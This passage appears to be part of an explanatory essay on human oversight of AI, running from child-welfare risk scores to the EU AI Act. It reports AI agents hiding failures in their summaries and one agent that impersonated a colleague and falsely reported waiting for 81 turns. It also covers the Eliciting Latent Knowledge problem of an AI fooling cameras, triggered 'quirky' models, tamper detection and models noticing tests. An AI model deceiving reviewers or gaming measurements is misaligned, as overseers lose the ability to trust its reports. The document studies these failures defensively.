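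Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing military tasks. The published evidence supports his explanation better than a claim that AI alone caused the strike. The outdated entry existed before Maven processed it, but faster processing gave people less time to find it.

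### Child-welfare screeners who overrode wrong scores

People can do much better when they have other information. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. Since 2016, they have also seen a computer-generated risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. For a time, a technical fault caused some of the inputs to be miscalculated, so the screen showed wrong scores as if they were valid.

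De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even for the highest scores, where rejecting the recommendation to investigate required a supervisor's approval.

The screeners had the caller's account, which the score did not use, and could look up the family's records themselves. They also heard the allegation before they saw the score, which may have helped. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own. In the cockpit experiment, by contrast, the fire warning came before the pilots had any reason to look at the other indicators.

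The study does not show that screeners knew a score was wrong. They may have given weight to facts that a correct score would also have reflected. The recalculated score was also only an estimate of risk, so a decision that agreed with it could still be wrong.

Later research in the same county found a similar pattern. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analyzed four years of decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points. With the workers' decisions, it was 9. This shows that the workers were not just copying the score, although a smaller gap does not by itself mean more accurate decisions. In interviews for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman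 and colleagues found that workers relied on case details that the algorithm lacked, but also felt pressure from the organization to follow it.

### When the AI's report is the reading

A software developer who gives an AI agent a long task often reads only its closing summary. If the agent worked around a problem without mentioning it, the developer is left with a silent fault. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's report can hide failures, and that the reasoning the agent displays may not be what led to its actions.

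Suppose an agent has to combine sales figures from three regions and one region's file is missing. It might use last year's figures instead and produce a table that looks complete. The reviewer would see nothing odd unless the summary mentioned the substitution.

Omissions can also make an agent look better. As an illustration, suppose that 5 tasks in 100 run into an obstacle:

| Share of obstacles the agent mentions | Problems reported per 100 tasks | Obstacles hidden per 100 tasks | Share of clean reports that hide an obstacle |
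|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 70% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.6% |

A manager who counted only reported problems would see an improvement, although clean reports had become three times as likely to be wrong. To measure the real rate, someone has to compare a sample of reports with records that the agent did not write, such as the computer's log of which files the agent opened.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for 81 turns, most of the task, that it was still waiting for a reply. Anyone who opened the chat could have seen that the message had gone to the wrong person.

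Their study covers 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72% of the runs, the record already contained evidence against the error before the task failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it:

0.72 × 0.88 ≈ 63% of all the failed runs

A language model did this analysis and may have introduced errors of its own. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail. A plain text search also found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. That output was misleading in the same way as the light at Three Mile Island.

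### The diamond that every camera shows

Logs and files give a reviewer something to compare with an agent's report. Review is harder if the AI can affect every measurement the reviewer has. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating the doors, locks and other machinery. People judge the AI's plans by what the cameras are predicted to show. A plan might let the diamond disappear while every camera still shows it in place, for example because pictures of it hang in front of the lenses.

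To choose good plans, the AI needs a detailed model of what will happen in the vault, so something inside it may represent the fact that the diamond is gone. The researchers ask how to train a "reporter", an added part of the system that answers questions, to state that fact. People can train it only on cases where they know the answer themselves. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

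| What happened | What the cameras show | Reporter that states what the AI knows | Reporter that predicts what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, cameras working | Diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Diamond stolen, cameras working | Empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Diamond stolen, cameras fooled | Diamond | "Gone" | "Safe" |

Training can cover the first two rows and any trick that people can recognize. The reporters differ on tricks that nobody understands, which training cannot cover, so more training examples of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

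The researchers considered ways to favor the reporter that states what the AI knows, such as penalizing complicated reporters. For each proposal, they looked for a conceivable case in which it would fail. A penalty on complexity, for instance, might fail if the AI's internal model is very unlike human concepts, because imitating a person might then be simpler than translating the model. A method that fails this demanding test may still work on real systems. The center later received 197 proposals in a prize contest and paid out $274,000, but none solved the problem.

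### Detecting tampered measurements

Researchers have since built small versions of the problem in which they know the truth. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four text datasets in which each example has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When all the measurements were positive, either the outcome was real or something had tampered with them. A detector had to distinguish these cases using a language model's internal activity, after training on simpler examples with trustworthy labels. The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of perfect.

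In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. A simple statistical test on the models' internal activity could often recover the right answer. The best version closed 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful conditions, and 75% on questions harder than those used to build the test. This is encouraging evidence that a model's internal activity can contain information missing from its answer. But the researchers created this fault deliberately, with a known trigger, and a fault that develops by accident may look different inside the model.

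Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, later tested many ways of spotting unusual internal activity in similar models. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and the researchers thought high-stakes use would require further advances. For now, these detectors are best used as an extra warning, and a reviewer still needs a source of information outside the AI's control.

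### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, resist the tendency to over-rely on them, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organizations that use the systems to choose overseers with suitable training and authority. If those organizations control the input data, they must also ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose.

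Article 15 calls for resilience against errors and faults, and mentions backup systems as one way to achieve it. None of these articles expressly requires the overseer to have an independent source of information. The Act comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally verify a match separately. But if both look at the same poor image, they can make the same mistake.

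Most of these duties do not apply yet, because EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them:

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | Since February 2025 |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Oversight and input data for most high-risk uses | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| The same for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

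The EU's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions, but it does not specify what information the human must have. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a European equivalent of Maven.

### Three proposals from 2026

Researchers have tried to make "effective oversight" more specific than the law does:

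| | Main concern | Main proposal | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Unclear roles | Separate layers of oversight | Experts from several fields |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Overseers losing attention and skill | Deliberate pauses, job rotation and practice | Review of earlier research |
| Wang and colleagues | Errors that nobody acts on | Checks that act on contradicting evidence | 95 failed runs |

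*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a person who corrects single outputs in real time from developers who look for patterns over many outputs and compliance officers who enforce rules. This division of roles is useful for dealing with outdated data. An officer with minutes to review one target may have no reason to question it, but someone looking across the whole database could list every site whose images were more than a year old. In the paper's medical example, a radiologist checks an AI's reading of a brain scan. The radiologist can look at the scan and catch an AI that misread it, but would need some other record to catch a scan filed under the wrong patient's name.

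Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop reading what they approve. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. Pausing at important decisions and rotating reviewers should help reviewers stay attentive, but attentive reviewers still need evidence other than the agent's account.

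Wang and colleagues recommend fixing the terms of a task before it starts, having a separate judge read the evidence that the agents ignored, and checking the agents' beliefs against the environment. Checking against the environment is the strongest protection against false data, because a judge that reads only the record of a run can spot a contradiction in it but will probably accept a false fact that nothing in the record contradicts. The three proposals are compatible, but an organization that can make only one improvement should give its reviewers direct access to the files, images or systems that the AI describes.

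### Where the aviation comparison holds and where it fails

Most of the methods for checking sensors also apply to human review of AI. A designer can trace each statement in an AI's report to its source, ask whether one fault could make both the report and the check on it wrong, and require that check before any action that would be hard to undo.

The comparison between flight instruments and AI reports fails when it comes to predicting errors. Physics determines what a blocked pitot tube will show at each altitude, so engineers can calculate the error in advance and teach pilots to recognize it. Nobody can similarly calculate what an AI model will leave out of a report, and a new version of the model may leave out something else.

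An AI model also differs from a pitot tube because its training can reward outputs that people or automatic graders rate highly. If the graders cannot see an omission, a report that leaves out a failure may score better than one that includes it. The model's errors can then lean toward what reviewers want to read, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone. At Texas City, the false level reading matched the operators' expectations by coincidence, but training can make such matches common.

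This bias also weakens voting among models. Two copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement adds little evidence that they are right, just as two GPS receivers can agree because they pick up the same false signal. Models from different companies are less alike, but they learn from much of the same text and by similar methods.

Testing is easier in one respect, because a company can run an AI model through thousands of tasks at little cost, while a manufacturer struggles to recruit 30 crews. If testers remove a needed file in 3,000 tasks and the model mentions it every time, the formula for crews limits the plausible omission rate to about:

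3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

That limit holds only for that version of the model and that kind of obstacle. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary work. A pitot tube cannot detect that it is in a wind tunnel, but a model may pick up signs that a task is a test. Testers should also place obstacles in ordinary work where a mistake would do no harm, and compare the model's reports with records that it cannot edit.
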